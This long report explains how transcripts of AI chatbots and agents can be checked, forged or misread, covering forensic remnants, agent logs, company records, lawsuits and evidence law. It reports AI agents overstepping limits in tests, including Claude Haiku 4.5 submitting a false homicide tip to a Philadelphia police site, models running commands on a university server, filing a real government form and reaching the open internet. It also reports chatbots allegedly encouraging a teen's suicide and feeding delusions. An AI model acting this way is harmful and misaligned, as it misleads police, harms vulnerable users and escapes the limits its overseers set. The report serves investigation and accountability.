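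Whether deleted chats survive depends on the app. In a test of the iPhone app, Dakota State University (2023) found no trace of a conversation the tester created and then deleted. Comeaux and colleagues did find deleted chats in companion apps. After they deleted a Replika account, the phone still held complete conversations in the app's crash reports. When they cleared a chat on Linky.AI, the app gave the conversation a new identifier and left the old log in place. Persona.AI and Fantasy.AI kept deleted messages in a file where their databases record recent changes.

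These remnants can help an honest accuser who has lost a chat, or show that someone deleted the messages that provoked a reply, but they can be tampered with. Four of the six apps stored their logs in unencrypted databases. Kindroid encrypted some of its files but used the user's ID as the password, so anyone with the ID could read and presumably rewrite them. Comeaux and colleagues worked on a simulated phone with its security restrictions removed, and a determined forger could do the same. Two matching copies are therefore much better evidence if the accuser controlled only one of them.

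When people run models on their own computers, there may be no company copy of the chat to compare with the transcript. LM Studio, a popular program for running models locally, saves each chat as a JSON file with the times, model and settings. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) calls this file the "crown jewel" and considers it good enough for a near-perfect reconstruction of the chat. That assessment is fair if the user hasn't changed the file, but they can do so with any text editor.

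### The logs of coding agents

Complaints about agents are often about their actions. Claude Code and Codex save a log of each session by default, and Zhu and colleagues drew on 4,265 such sessions from 43 developers. The logs record the user's messages, the agent's visible output, the permission mode, and every tool call with its result and time. If a developer complains that an agent deleted a database without asking, the log should therefore contain the command, its result and the permission mode in force.

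The logs also record token counts, which an investigator can check against the text. At each step the agent passes the conversation so far to the model, so the input normally grows as replies and tool results accumulate. In the Claude sessions it grew in 99.6% of steps, by an average of 1,719 tokens. If a forger adds a 300-word threat to a short reply without changing the counts, the recorded output count will be too small for the text, and the next input count may be too small as well. An output count larger than the visible text would explain is not suspicious, because it includes reasoning that the reader can't see.

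Even an unaltered log can mislead readers about what the model knew. When the context nears its limit, the agent replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. Zhu and colleagues detected compaction in 9.7% of sessions, usually while the agent was in the middle of a task. If a developer had written "never touch the live database" and the summary omitted it, the log would still contain the instruction although the model no longer had it. If the agent then changed the database, it would have done something harmful, but it would be wrong to accuse it of knowingly disobeying.

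Gruber and Hilgert worked out which OpenClaw files matter by installing the program on a virtual computer and comparing copies of the disk from before and after each action. OpenClaw writes a transcript of each session and a separate log of events. Both record tool calls, so a call that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests someone has tampered with the transcript.

An investigator has to make that comparison quickly, because OpenClaw's clean-up routine deletes running logs more than 24 hours old. Transcripts last longer, because when a user deletes a session, the program keeps the transcript file and adds "deleted" and the time to its name.

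OpenClaw doesn't save the full context it gives the model. It builds that context from several files, including ones that describe the agent's personality and what it remembers about its owner. The transcript records changes the agent makes to these files with its own tools, but not changes the owner makes by hand. An owner could add an instruction to be hostile to humans, let the agent post on Moltbook and then remove the instruction. The transcript would be genuine, but the hostility would look spontaneous.

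The transcript can also contain text that nobody saw at the time, such as reasoning that the program filtered out before displaying the reply. Someone who finds an alarming line in the file should check whether the agent sent it to the user before reporting that it did.

Some agents run on a company's servers instead, and their logs may be public. *AgentLogs* (2026) collected logs from GitHub, a code-sharing site that displays the sessions of its cloud coding agents on public projects. A reader can open the log on GitHub rather than trust a file from the accuser. Published research data are less useful for checking a transcript. Zhu and colleagues, for example, removed the messages and the text of tool calls to protect the developers' privacy.

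### Matching an export against a shared link

An investigator who has both a ChatGPT export and a shared link can use the link to test part of the export. Suppose the user in the crime-story example supplied both. The table shows the visible messages in the export, with short labels in place of the long identifiers found in a real file.

| Node | Parent | Writer | Message | On the shared page? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
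| 1 | Start | User | Asks the chatbot to play a blackmailer | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | Chatbot | Agrees | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | User | Has found the second set of accounts | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | Chatbot | Asks who else knows | Yes |
| 5 | 4 | User | Nobody yet, but will call the police in the morning | Yes |
| 6a | 5 | Chatbot | Steps out of the part and asks whether to continue | No |
| 6b | 5 | Chatbot | Makes the threat | Yes |

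The investigator looks up the identifier at the end of the link's address in the export's list of shared links. The matching entry gives the conversation's identifier, which leads to the right tree. If the link isn't listed, the user may have created it after downloading the export, or the chat may belong to somebody else's account.

The investigator next lists the branches. Nodes 6a and 6b have no child nodes, so each is the end of a branch. Following the parents back from each one gives two conversations, which share their first five messages. The investigator compares both with the shared page, message by message, and finds that only the branch ending in 6b matches.

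Checking only the branch that ends at the current node could make a genuine shared page look fake, because the user may have switched to another version after sharing the chat. The conversation may also have continued since the snapshot, so a genuine page may match only the first part of a branch. Differences in formatting don't matter, such as when the export marks bold text with asterisks and the page displays it in bold. If the page provides times and model names, the investigator can compare those too.

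If the threat is worded differently in the page and the file, the investigator should generally trust the page's wording, because the user could have edited the file but not OpenAI's copy. If everything matches, the export is probably accurate for messages 1 to 5 and 6b.

The match can't confirm anything that the page leaves out. The user could have deleted 6a from the file to hide the chatbot's milder answer, or someone defending the chatbot could have invented 6a, and the other messages would still match the page. The hidden nodes and the custom instructions could also have been deleted or invented. These and replies like 6a are the main reasons to ask for an export.

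To test 6a, the investigator can save the existing page, then ask the user to switch to the other version of the reply and update the link. The new page should match the branch ending in 6a. Some users have lost the controls for switching between versions, so being unable to switch isn't suspicious.

For the rest, it helps to watch the user request a new export and download it straight onto the investigator's computer, so that the user has no chance to edit the file. The user could still have deleted whole conversations from the account beforehand, and these would be missing from the new export.

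### Editing the file, and what a hash proves

Without a link or a supervised download, an export is only as reliable as the person who supplies it. Someone with a text editor can change "I won't help with that" to "Here is how to do it" in a few seconds, without changing the times or the model name. The identifiers still work because they don't depend on the words in the message.

Forgers who invent an entire conversation have more details to get right than those who alter a real one. They might date a reply before the question it answers, or give a node a parent that doesn't exist. A reply dated June 2025 and attributed to GPT-5 would have the wrong date or the wrong model, since OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Checking for such errors is worthwhile, but it is much better at exposing an invented conversation than a genuine one with a single altered sentence.

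People sometimes offer a hash of the file as proof that it is genuine, but as with a saved web page, the hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone computed it. If a user rewrites a reply on Tuesday and sends a journalist the file's hash on Wednesday, the hash doesn't show what the file contained on Monday. A hash chain, in which software hashes each log entry together with the one before it, has the same weakness if someone can alter an entry before the software hashes it.

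The user also has to give the hash to someone else or publish it. If they keep it only on their own computer, they can edit the file and compute a new hash.

Comparing hashes can also make an honest user look guilty. Each export covers the whole account, so two genuine exports from the same account will usually have different hashes if the user has had even one new chat in between. An investigator comparing two exports should find the disputed conversation in each and compare the messages. If a reply with the same identifier has different words in the two files, somebody has probably edited at least one of them.

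## Developers as keepers of the full record, 2024 to 2026

If two exports from one account disagree about a reply, the company that runs the chatbot can often find out which is right by checking its own copy. Nobody else can verify as much. But the company doesn't keep everything, it may owe the user confidentiality, and in many disputes it is the accused party.

### What the company can look up

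A company can check a transcript most easily when the accuser supplies the conversation's identifier, which appears in the export. An employee with access can then see whether the conversation exists and read the messages in order. Depending on what the company logs, the employee may also see the system prompt, custom instructions and tool results, the model that wrote each reply, and any replies the user discarded or rewrote.

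A screenshot has no chat identifier. If the accuser gives their account name and a rough time, an employee can find the chat quickly. Otherwise the company has to search everybody's chats for the words in the screenshot. In May 2025 OpenAI told a New York court that it had no mechanism for searching a large set of chat logs for specific content and would have to design one. News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of news organisations suing the company, quote that statement in a court motion and call it untrue. Searches on that scale are possible, and Anthropic ran one to find models that had reached the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

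If the company finds the disputed words in its logs and reports this honestly, that settles whether the transcript is authentic. If it finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how much the company has kept. Suppose it still holds 90% of the conversations from the month in question, and its search finds any chat it holds. Finding nothing then lowers the probability that a screenshot is genuine from 50% to about 9%, a far bigger drop than failing to reproduce a rare reply would justify. But if the accuser used a kind of chat that the company has since erased, the search would find nothing whether or not the screenshot is genuine, and the probability stays at 50%.

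A verifier also has to request the record from the right company. Many apps use a model from OpenAI or Anthropic under another brand, and the conversation as the user saw it may exist only in the app developer's records.

### What the company has erased or can't discuss

When a user deletes a chat, it normally disappears from their history at once, and the company erases its own copy some time later. Temporary chats never enter the history, and the company erases those on a schedule too. An accuser who used a temporary chat probably has no export or shared link, so a screenshot may soon be the only record left. An investigator should therefore ask the company as early as possible to preserve the conversation.

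Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the model's developer discards each request and reply after sending the reply. A hospital could have good reasons to want one. If a doctor there later complained about a reply, the complaint could be checked only against the hospital's own logs, and the developer could truthfully say that it had no record.

Lawsuits can interrupt these schedules. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the newspaper asked a court to make OpenAI keep all users' conversations indefinitely, including ones they had deleted. OpenAI says it fought this and "restored our users' control". Some chats from that period may therefore have been kept longer than usual, so it is worth asking the company even about chats the user deleted.

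Even when the company has the chat, it may not be free to discuss it. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and a company that answered accusations by publishing the accuser's conversations would frighten off honest complainants. Users may object even to the company's staff and contractors reading their chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy because outside companies review conversations without users' consent.

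An accuser can remove much of this obstacle by giving the company written permission to talk to one named journalist about one specific conversation. The company might still decline, perhaps because the chat contains details about other people, but it could no longer cite the accuser's privacy as a reason.

### What a public response establishes

A confirmation is most convincing when it embarrasses the company and includes details that outsiders didn't have. In a copyright case against Anthropic, lawyers for several music publishers noticed errors in a citation in an Anthropic employee's testimony. The Decoder's *Anthropic is forced to apologize after Claude undercuts its legal team* reports that Anthropic admitted in a court filing that Claude had invented the title and authors. The company explained that its lawyers had asked Claude to format a citation for a real article and that Claude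 had got the link, year and publication right, which the publishers could not have learned from the testimony. Anthropic also called the error an "honest citation mistake", a judgement about blame that no one can confirm from a log.

Fakes sometimes favour the company. After Anthropic accidentally released some of Claude Code's source code in 2026, an image resembling a post on Claude's blog spread on X, presenting the leak as an April Fools' prank. Lead Stories asked Anthropic about it for *Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code Was NOT An April Fools'* (2026), and the company replied that the leak was real and caused by human error. This is good evidence that the leak was real, because the prank story would have been more comfortable for Anthropic.

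A fix or an apology that doesn't dispute the report is weaker evidence than a confirmation, but often strong enough. Pato Molina, chief technology officer of the Argentine financial company Belo, complained on X that Anthropic had shut down more than 60 of the firm's Claude accounts without warning, and posted a screenshot of the notice. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude shut down firm without explanation, claims CTO*, the firm later got its access back, and the suspension was deemed a false positive. The reversal left no reasonable doubt that the suspension had happened, but it doesn't confirm that Belo had no warning or that every word in the screenshot was genuine.

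A viral post on X falsely claimed that Anthropic had banned a Claude user, with a message saying the user had been "banned and reported to authorities". BleepingComputer's *Anthropic* reports that the company denied the message was real. The story was believable because Anthropic bans so many accounts. By its own count, it banned 11.4 million between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Readers could not have told the false notice from Belo's real one by plausibility alone.

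Anthropic was in a good position to make this denial. The notices in an app are normally fixed text, so an engineer can search them to establish that a particular one doesn't exist. An engineer can't search everything Claude might write, so a company that denies a chatbot's reply should say what it searched. The user's export might later disprove a statement such as "We checked this account and found no such conversation." A vague statement such as "This does not reflect how our product behaves" could be true even if the reply is authentic. Google's statement about Gemini's "please die" reply was similarly vague about what anyone had checked.

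A developer's silence or refusal to comment establishes very little. In October 2026, Philadelphia police announced that an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip about a murder. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* noted that Anthropic didn't immediately respond to a request for comment, but this wasn't a sign of evasion or of a hoax. Anthropic itself had told the police about the tip, and that Friday it published a report confirming the incident.

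### The Raine transcripts

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint quoted his conversations with ChatGPT, which they said had given him detailed instructions and encouraged him.

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the complaint included "selective portions of his chats that require more context". It did not claim that the quotations were invented. OpenAI submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, so the public could not read them, and said it had limited how much sensitive evidence it cited openly. The dispute was therefore more about completeness and blame than about whether the quoted replies were authentic.

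Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI, citing the sealed logs, said Adam had told ChatGPT he first had suicidal thoughts at age 11, years before he used the chatbot. He had also reportedly written that people he trusted ignored his cries for help, and that a higher dose of his medication had made his depression worse. OpenAI argued that he had misused the product and broken its terms, which prohibit asking for advice about suicide. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response "disturbing" and said that OpenAI was blaming everyone else, including Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to work.

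OpenAI had a fair point about context, since a complaint is written to win a case and any long conversation looks different in extracts. But until the transcripts became public, readers could compare the family's selection only with OpenAI's. The passages OpenAI chose are also more about the causes of Adam's death than about what ChatGPT wrote. They don't make the quoted replies less harmful, and a jury might think ChatGPT should have responded more carefully after being told all this.

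On 17 December 2025, OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision on what to make public. The family's choice is some evidence that they weren't relying on the rest staying hidden from readers. OpenAI's use of the seal isn't evidence of concealment either, because the court had the transcripts from the start.

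### The Soelberg chats

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Greenwich, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT fed Soelberg's delusions, including the belief that his mother was spying on him.

Adams's estate says that OpenAI has withheld the full chats, so here the complaint about missing context comes from the other side. Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Massachusetts*, a press release from the law firm representing Soelberg's estate, does quote some replies that its attorneys had reviewed. When Soelberg asked ChatGPT for a clinical evaluation, it put his "Delusion Risk Score" at "Near zero". The firm describes hundreds of hours of conversation over several months, so the quotations cover only a small part of it. The rest might contain repeated advice to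 see a doctor, which would help OpenAI, or encouragement in the final days, which would help the estates.

Caution about handing over such chats is reasonable, because the account belonged to Soelberg rather than his mother, and he may have written about relatives and former friends who have nothing to do with the lawsuit. These concerns are a better argument for restricting who reads the chats than for withholding them from a court. OpenAI argued in the Raine case that the court needed "the full picture", and the same reasoning applies to Soelberg's conversations.

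OpenAI's record could also clear up smaller confusions. The law firm's press release names the model as GPT-4o, while the federal judge's ruling, as quoted in Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, calls it "GPT-o4". OpenAI used similar names for different models, so a slip like this could send an expert to test the wrong one. (The press release also puts Greenwich in Massachusetts. It is in Connecticut.)

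OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the case brought by Soelberg's estate, arguing that the two lawsuits were an improper attempt to recover twice for the same events. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, reasoning that whether ChatGPT's replies caused Adams's death is a different question from whether they caused Soelberg's suicide. By then the suit from Adams's estate, in California state court, had been joined with a dozen others against OpenAI.

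### The New York Times and 20 million chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles, and argued that ChatGPT could reproduce some of them almost word for word. In February 2024 OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated prompts to force the model to repeat its training text, known in the case as regurgitation. OpenAI said this was a misuse of ChatGPT and not how people use it.

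Getting a model to reproduce an article with unusual prompts shows that the model can reproduce it, but not how often ordinary users get the same result. The Times needed ordinary users' chats to find that out, and only OpenAI had them.

The news organisations first asked for 120 million conversations (Lee, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026), then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025, however, OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this in November, finding that the other chats were also relevant because they could help show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the plaintiffs' work. She rejected OpenAI's privacy objection again in December (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld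 her order on 5 January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026).

Lee explains that in the order, Stein called users' privacy interest in their conversations "sincere" but thought three things protected it well enough: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and an existing court order restricting what the lawyers could do with the material. OpenAI complied but still called the demand an invasion of the privacy of people with no part in the case.

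In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), these dated from before the company introduced a filter to block regurgitation. A sample taken after such a fix would understate the product's earlier misbehaviour.

By September 2026, both sides had results from experts. All the figures below come from OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), including those it attributes to the plaintiffs' experts.

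| Whose experts | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 million users' chats | 24 verbatim passages, or 1 in about 830,000 chats |
| The Times and the Daily News group | Users' chats | 0.00011%, or 1 in about 900,000 |
| Ziff Davis | Users' chats | 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | Users' chats | 0.000008%, or 1 in 12.5 million |
| The Intercept | Users' chats | 0.000002%, or 1 in 50 million |
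| OpenAI | Over 68,000 replies to prompts about 710 articles | No verbatim passages |
| OpenAI | Over 9,400 prompts designed to extract 19 articles | 2.3% of the articles' text on average |
| The Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | Over 250 million prompts designed to extract articles | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles; under 4.4% of the text of those, on average |

The rates reported for users' chats can't all have the same basis. A rate of one in 50 million would be less than half a conversation in a sample of 20 million, so The Intercept's expert must have searched a larger set or counted something other than conversations. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* mentions 68 alleged regurgitations from 108 million conversations, the combined size of the two sets Wang ordered.

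OpenAI's study found no regurgitation in 68,000 replies. At the rate the company's expert found in users' chats, that many replies would contain about 0.08 verbatim passages on average, so zero was the most likely result anyway. The study is therefore informative only if asking about an article makes regurgitation much more likely than it is in an average chat, which it may well do.

These passages are rare, but OpenAI had preserved tens of billions of logs, according to Lee. At a rate of 24 in 20 million, 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000 verbatim passages. The passages are short (the two longest lengths that OpenAI cites are 29 and 43 words), but a search for verbatim text would not count a close paraphrase of a whole article.

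The plaintiffs' main complaint is about how OpenAI assembled the sample, which the experts' agreement that regurgitation is rare doesn't address. In July 2026 they asked the court to punish the company. News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, some after the court had ordered it to preserve them. They also say it replaced millions of the logs they had requested and removed so much text from the rest that the sample became "unusable". Heavy redaction could hide regurgitation, because a search for an exact passage may fail if software has removed names from it.

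"Deleted or compressed" covers two different situations, since a company can decompress a file but may not be able to recover a deleted one. Crane-Newman's *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI* refers to the destruction of millions of chat histories, not billions. She writes for the New York Daily News, one of the plaintiffs. Much of the motion's account of what an OpenAI witness admitted is blacked out, so outsiders can't judge that part.

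An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused The New York Times of persisting in its efforts to invade users' privacy (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). In August the company told the court that it had neither broken the preservation order nor misrepresented its ability to search (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026).

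Missing chats would distort the measured rate of regurgitation only if they differed from the chats that remain, for example because people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall deleted their chats more often. If OpenAI lost a random half of its logs, the remaining half would contain regurgitation at about the same rate. Nobody can tell from the remaining chats whether the missing ones differed.

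The plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats and to find that the full logs would have contained substantial regurgitation. This sanctions motion was still pending on 4 September 2026, when OpenAI, Microsoft and the news organisations all asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) called this a critical new phase. PPC Land reports that the plaintiffs held back their claims about OpenAI's outputs pending a decision on sanctions. OpenAI's timeline of the case runs to 30 October and lists no decision on sanctions or summary judgment.

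### When the accused keeps the record

In all three disputes, the company best able to authenticate the evidence had a strong financial interest in what it showed. Such a company can skew the evidence without forging anything, by searching more thoroughly for material that helps its case than for material that doesn't, or by letting scheduled deletions continue.

Companies fairly reply that users are selective too. Grieving parents choose which messages to quote, newspapers choose which prompts to try, and someone seeking attention on X may post only the worst of 20 replies. Character.AI said that Sewell Setzer had rewritten some of his chatbot's replies, which outsiders would have struggled to discover. Ignoring everything companies report about their own logs would leave accusers' selections unchecked.

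A user's selective account is easier to expose, however, than a company's. The company can look up whatever a user crops out of a conversation, but a user can contradict the company's selective description of a log only with an export or another copy, and everyone else needs a court order. An accuser who has an export should therefore store a copy safely before the company comments. The company then has a practical reason to be accurate, because it doesn't know which of its statements the export could disprove.

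Privacy limits what a company can disclose, but it rarely justifies saying nothing. With the user's permission, a company could confirm the time of a conversation, the model used and whether a quoted reply matches its log, without publishing the rest of the conversation. If it cites privacy and refuses to confirm even these details, readers should treat the report as unconfirmed rather than false.

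### The tip in the police records

When an AI agent sends something to an outsider, the recipient may have a record that neither the user nor the developer controls. Anthropic described such a case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026.

On 18 July, during a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide, on a site where Philadelphia police collect tips. In the message it submitted, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*,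 the page contained no description of a suspect, and Claude left the name and contact fields blank.

Anthropic discovered on 28 September that Claude had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia crime website, and told the police on 7 October. The police had not known about the tip. They then found it in the website's tip records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, 2026).

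The police records are much better evidence than Anthropic's word alone. The police controlled them and had no reason to help the company, whose delay in detecting and reporting the tip they called "unacceptable". The records show that the tip reached a real website and what happened to it there. They probably couldn't have shown that an AI wrote the tip, because an anonymous form looks much the same whoever fills it in.

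Anthropic's transcript showed the model, the task and the instructions. The instructions prohibited Claude from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic also concluded from the transcript that Claude seemed to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it said further analysis might change this view. The police records can't corroborate that conclusion, so it rests on the company's interpretation of its own log.

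A reader also has to check which details have two independent sources. Several news reports attribute the time of the tip, 11:27 p.m., to the police. But CBS News explains that Anthropic had given the police that time, so the police statement doesn't confirm it.

The comparison required both records to survive. Anthropic found the submission 72 days after it was made. If the company had erased its test transcripts after 30 days, it would have lost this one in mid-August, and the police would have had only an anonymous message in a spam folder. There would also have been nothing to check Anthropic's account against if the website had cleared its spam every month. Anyone investigating an agent's actions should ask the recipient to preserve its records, including spam, as soon as possible.

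Recipients' records are useful mainly for complaints about agents, which send emails, fill in forms and change other people's files. If a chatbot threatens a user in a private chat, no third party receives anything. Even with agents, outsiders may not know whom to ask. Anthropic's report also described a model that ran commands on a university's server and another that submitted a real government form. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic is withholding most of the organisations' names at their request, to protect their systems. Outsiders could check the Philadelphia case because the police chose to announce it.

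## Chatbot logs in court, 2024 to 2026

Unlike journalists and researchers, courts can order people to hand over records, have witnesses questioned under oath and punish anyone who forges evidence. But a US judge who lets a jury see a transcript has decided only that a reasonable jury could find it genuine.

### Getting a transcript before a jury

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who offers an item must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims. Suppose a woman testifies that she took a screenshot of her own chat, and the judge thinks there is a 30% chance that it is genuine. If reasonable jurors could believe her, Rule 901 lets them decide whether it is. Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, calls this a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026).

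The woman's own testimony is usually enough if she offers the screenshot as a picture of what she saw on her phone. To offer it as a complete record of what GPT-4o wrote that night, she needs a witness who knows how OpenAI stores chats.

Two rules in force since 2017 let a written certificate replace that witness. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person certifies that an electronic system produced the record and that the system gives accurate results. An OpenAI employee could certify a server record this way. Under Rule 902(14), a forensic examiner certifies a copy of data from a phone or computer, usually after checking that its hash matches the original's. The other side must get notice and a chance to inspect the material.

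The other side can still argue that certified information is unreliable, according to the official note to Rule 902(13), which Furman's report quotes. A matching hash shows that the examiner copied the phone accurately, but the user could have edited the file before it was copied.

Craig Ball, a Texas lawyer and expert on electronic evidence, raised a similar doubt in early 2024. According to the ABA Journal's *Can generative AI prompts be used for evidence?*, he exported his own ChatGPT history during a video call and found that the file lacked proper timestamps and his name. He also asked how a court could tell whether a user had generated the file themselves. His complaint about timestamps is out of date, since the JSON exports that Moore and colleagues studied include the time of each message. But anyone can edit the file, so his question about who generated it still applies. A court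 would probably let the jury see an export if the user testified that it was genuine, so Ball's doubts are mostly useful for cross-examining that user.

### The rest of the conversation

Rule 106 deals with cropping. If one side introduces part of a statement, the other can insist that the jury see, at the same time, any other part or related statement that it should in fairness consider. Since December 2023, the other side can do this even if the missing part would otherwise be inadmissible as hearsay.

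In the crime-story example, a lawyer might show the jury only the chatbot's threat about collecting the daughter from school. The chatbot's company could insist that the jury also see the opening request to play a blackmailer, and it would have a good argument for including the custom instructions. It might also ask to include the discarded reply in which the chatbot stopped playing the blackmailer, though a judge could decide that a reply the user rejected doesn't change the meaning of the one they kept.

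The rule helps only a party who knows what is missing and can get it. A company can usually look up the earlier turns, but a user who suspects that an unusual system prompt caused the reply would first have to get that prompt from the company.

### Hearsay and a machine's words

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove what the statement asserts. Courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions, because the other side can't cross-examine whoever made it. The federal definition covers only statements by a person, which leaves out a chatbot's reply. Extending the definition to AI wouldn't obviously help, since, as Furman points out, nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

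Hearsay is usually a side issue in a lawsuit over what a chatbot told someone. Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate says ChatGPT was wrong when it put his "Delusion Risk Score" near zero. The estate wants to prove that ChatGPT told him this and that he may have believed it. Even a human doctor's words wouldn't be hearsay if a party offered them for that purpose.

The user's own messages are statements by a person, so hearsay rules apply to them. Prosecutors can use a defendant's messages against him because the rules exempt an opposing party's statements. The defendant, however, needs a hearsay exception or Rule 106 to use his own messages as proof of what they say, for example to show that he was writing a novel because he told ChatGPT he was.

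Evidence law has a gap when someone offers a chatbot's answer as correct. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. No evidence rule squarely prevents this, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). The same gap would apply to a witness who testified that ChatGPT had admitted writing a disputed reply. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to AI statements, then use the existing exceptions to decide which ones a jury should hear.

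That seems a neat solution for the police officer. I'm less sure about the exceptions, many of which depend on ideas about human sincerity. For example, the rules admit an "excited utterance" because a startled person has had little time to invent a lie. It is hard to see an equivalent for a chatbot.

### Why a subpoena to the company may fail

Anyone who distrusts a user's export will want the company's copy, but a subpoena in a civil case may not get it. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when companies that transmit or store people's communications can disclose the contents. It has exceptions for law enforcement, but none for civil lawsuits.

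Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) says that chatbot companies probably fall under the Stored Communications Act because they both transmit messages and store a history of them. In *Crispin v. Christian Audigier*, a federal court in California applied the Act to Facebook and MySpace on similar grounds and protected private messages from civil subpoenas. But the article found no reported decision that directly applied the Act to a conversation between one person and a chatbot.

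A court could plausibly go the other way. Facebook carries messages between two people, while OpenAI's own system writes half of a ChatGPT conversation. That makes OpenAI look more like the recipient of the user's messages, and the Act allows disclosure with a recipient's consent. The Act's protection for stored material also depends on the company having no authority to read it for purposes beyond storage and processing. Many users let the company train models on their chats, which may well count as another purpose. (The order giving the New York Times 20 million chats is a poor guide here, since OpenAI was the defendant and had removed identifying details.)

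The simplest way to obtain records without breaching the Act is through the user. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit*, a court ruled that the city controlled text messages stored by its pager company because it had a right to obtain them, and ordered the city to authorise their release. In *Al Noaimi v. Zaid*, a Kansas court made a litigant consent to the release of his stored emails. By the same reasoning, a court could order a ChatGPT user to produce an export or consent to OpenAI releasing its copy. When the dispute is about tampering, consent is the better request, because the export would come from the person suspected of editing it.

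Prosecutors can get a warrant for the chatbot company's copy of a chat, but defendants can't. A defendant who believes a witness forged a chat may therefore have to rely on the witness's consent or a court order against the witness.

Police often don't need to get a conversation from the chatbot company, because it is on the suspect's phone. According to TechSpot, Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told The Washington Post that most people agree to a search when asked. Claiming that a chat was legal advice is unlikely to protect it. A federal judge ruled that Bradley Heppner, a financial executive later convicted of fraud, could not claim privilege over his conversations with Claude about possible defences. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to consult it.

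### Twelve cases

In 2026, Washington Post reporters Waldvogel and De Vynck searched public records and local news stories and found 12 court cases from the previous two years that cited chatbot logs (*They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*).

The true number is certainly higher than 12. The reporters point out that police and civil litigants don't have to present everything they collect. Local newspapers also tend to cover arson and stalking more than contract disputes. According to TechSpot, OpenAI alone disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police in the second half of 2025, more than four times as many as a year earlier. Some of those disclosures may not have included any conversations, and many will never reach a public courtroom, but 12 still looks like a small fraction of the total.

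The count also doesn't measure how well courts check these records, because it includes any case in which somebody cited a log. Several of the cases ended before anybody had to prove at trial that the chats were real. Ryan Schaefer, a Missouri student who asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know he had smashed up some cars, pleaded guilty. So did Darren Zhou, whom OpenAI had reported to the FBI after he described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. A teenager suing four social media companies settled with three of them and dropped his case against the fourth after defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history.

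### Logs that show what a user intended

In all three cases, the lawyers or police wanted what the user had written. The chatbot's replies were context, and its system prompt hardly mattered. An investigator with such a log has to establish who was typing, because an account in someone's name doesn't prove that they wrote every message. The phone's location, and details in the messages that few people knew, can help identify the writer.

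The best-known example is the prosecution of Jonathan Rinderknecht, a former Uber driver accused of starting a fire in the hills above Los Angeles just after midnight on 1 January 2025. Prosecutors said the fire smouldered underground for six days and became the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people. At the scene, Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault for a fire caused by their cigarettes.

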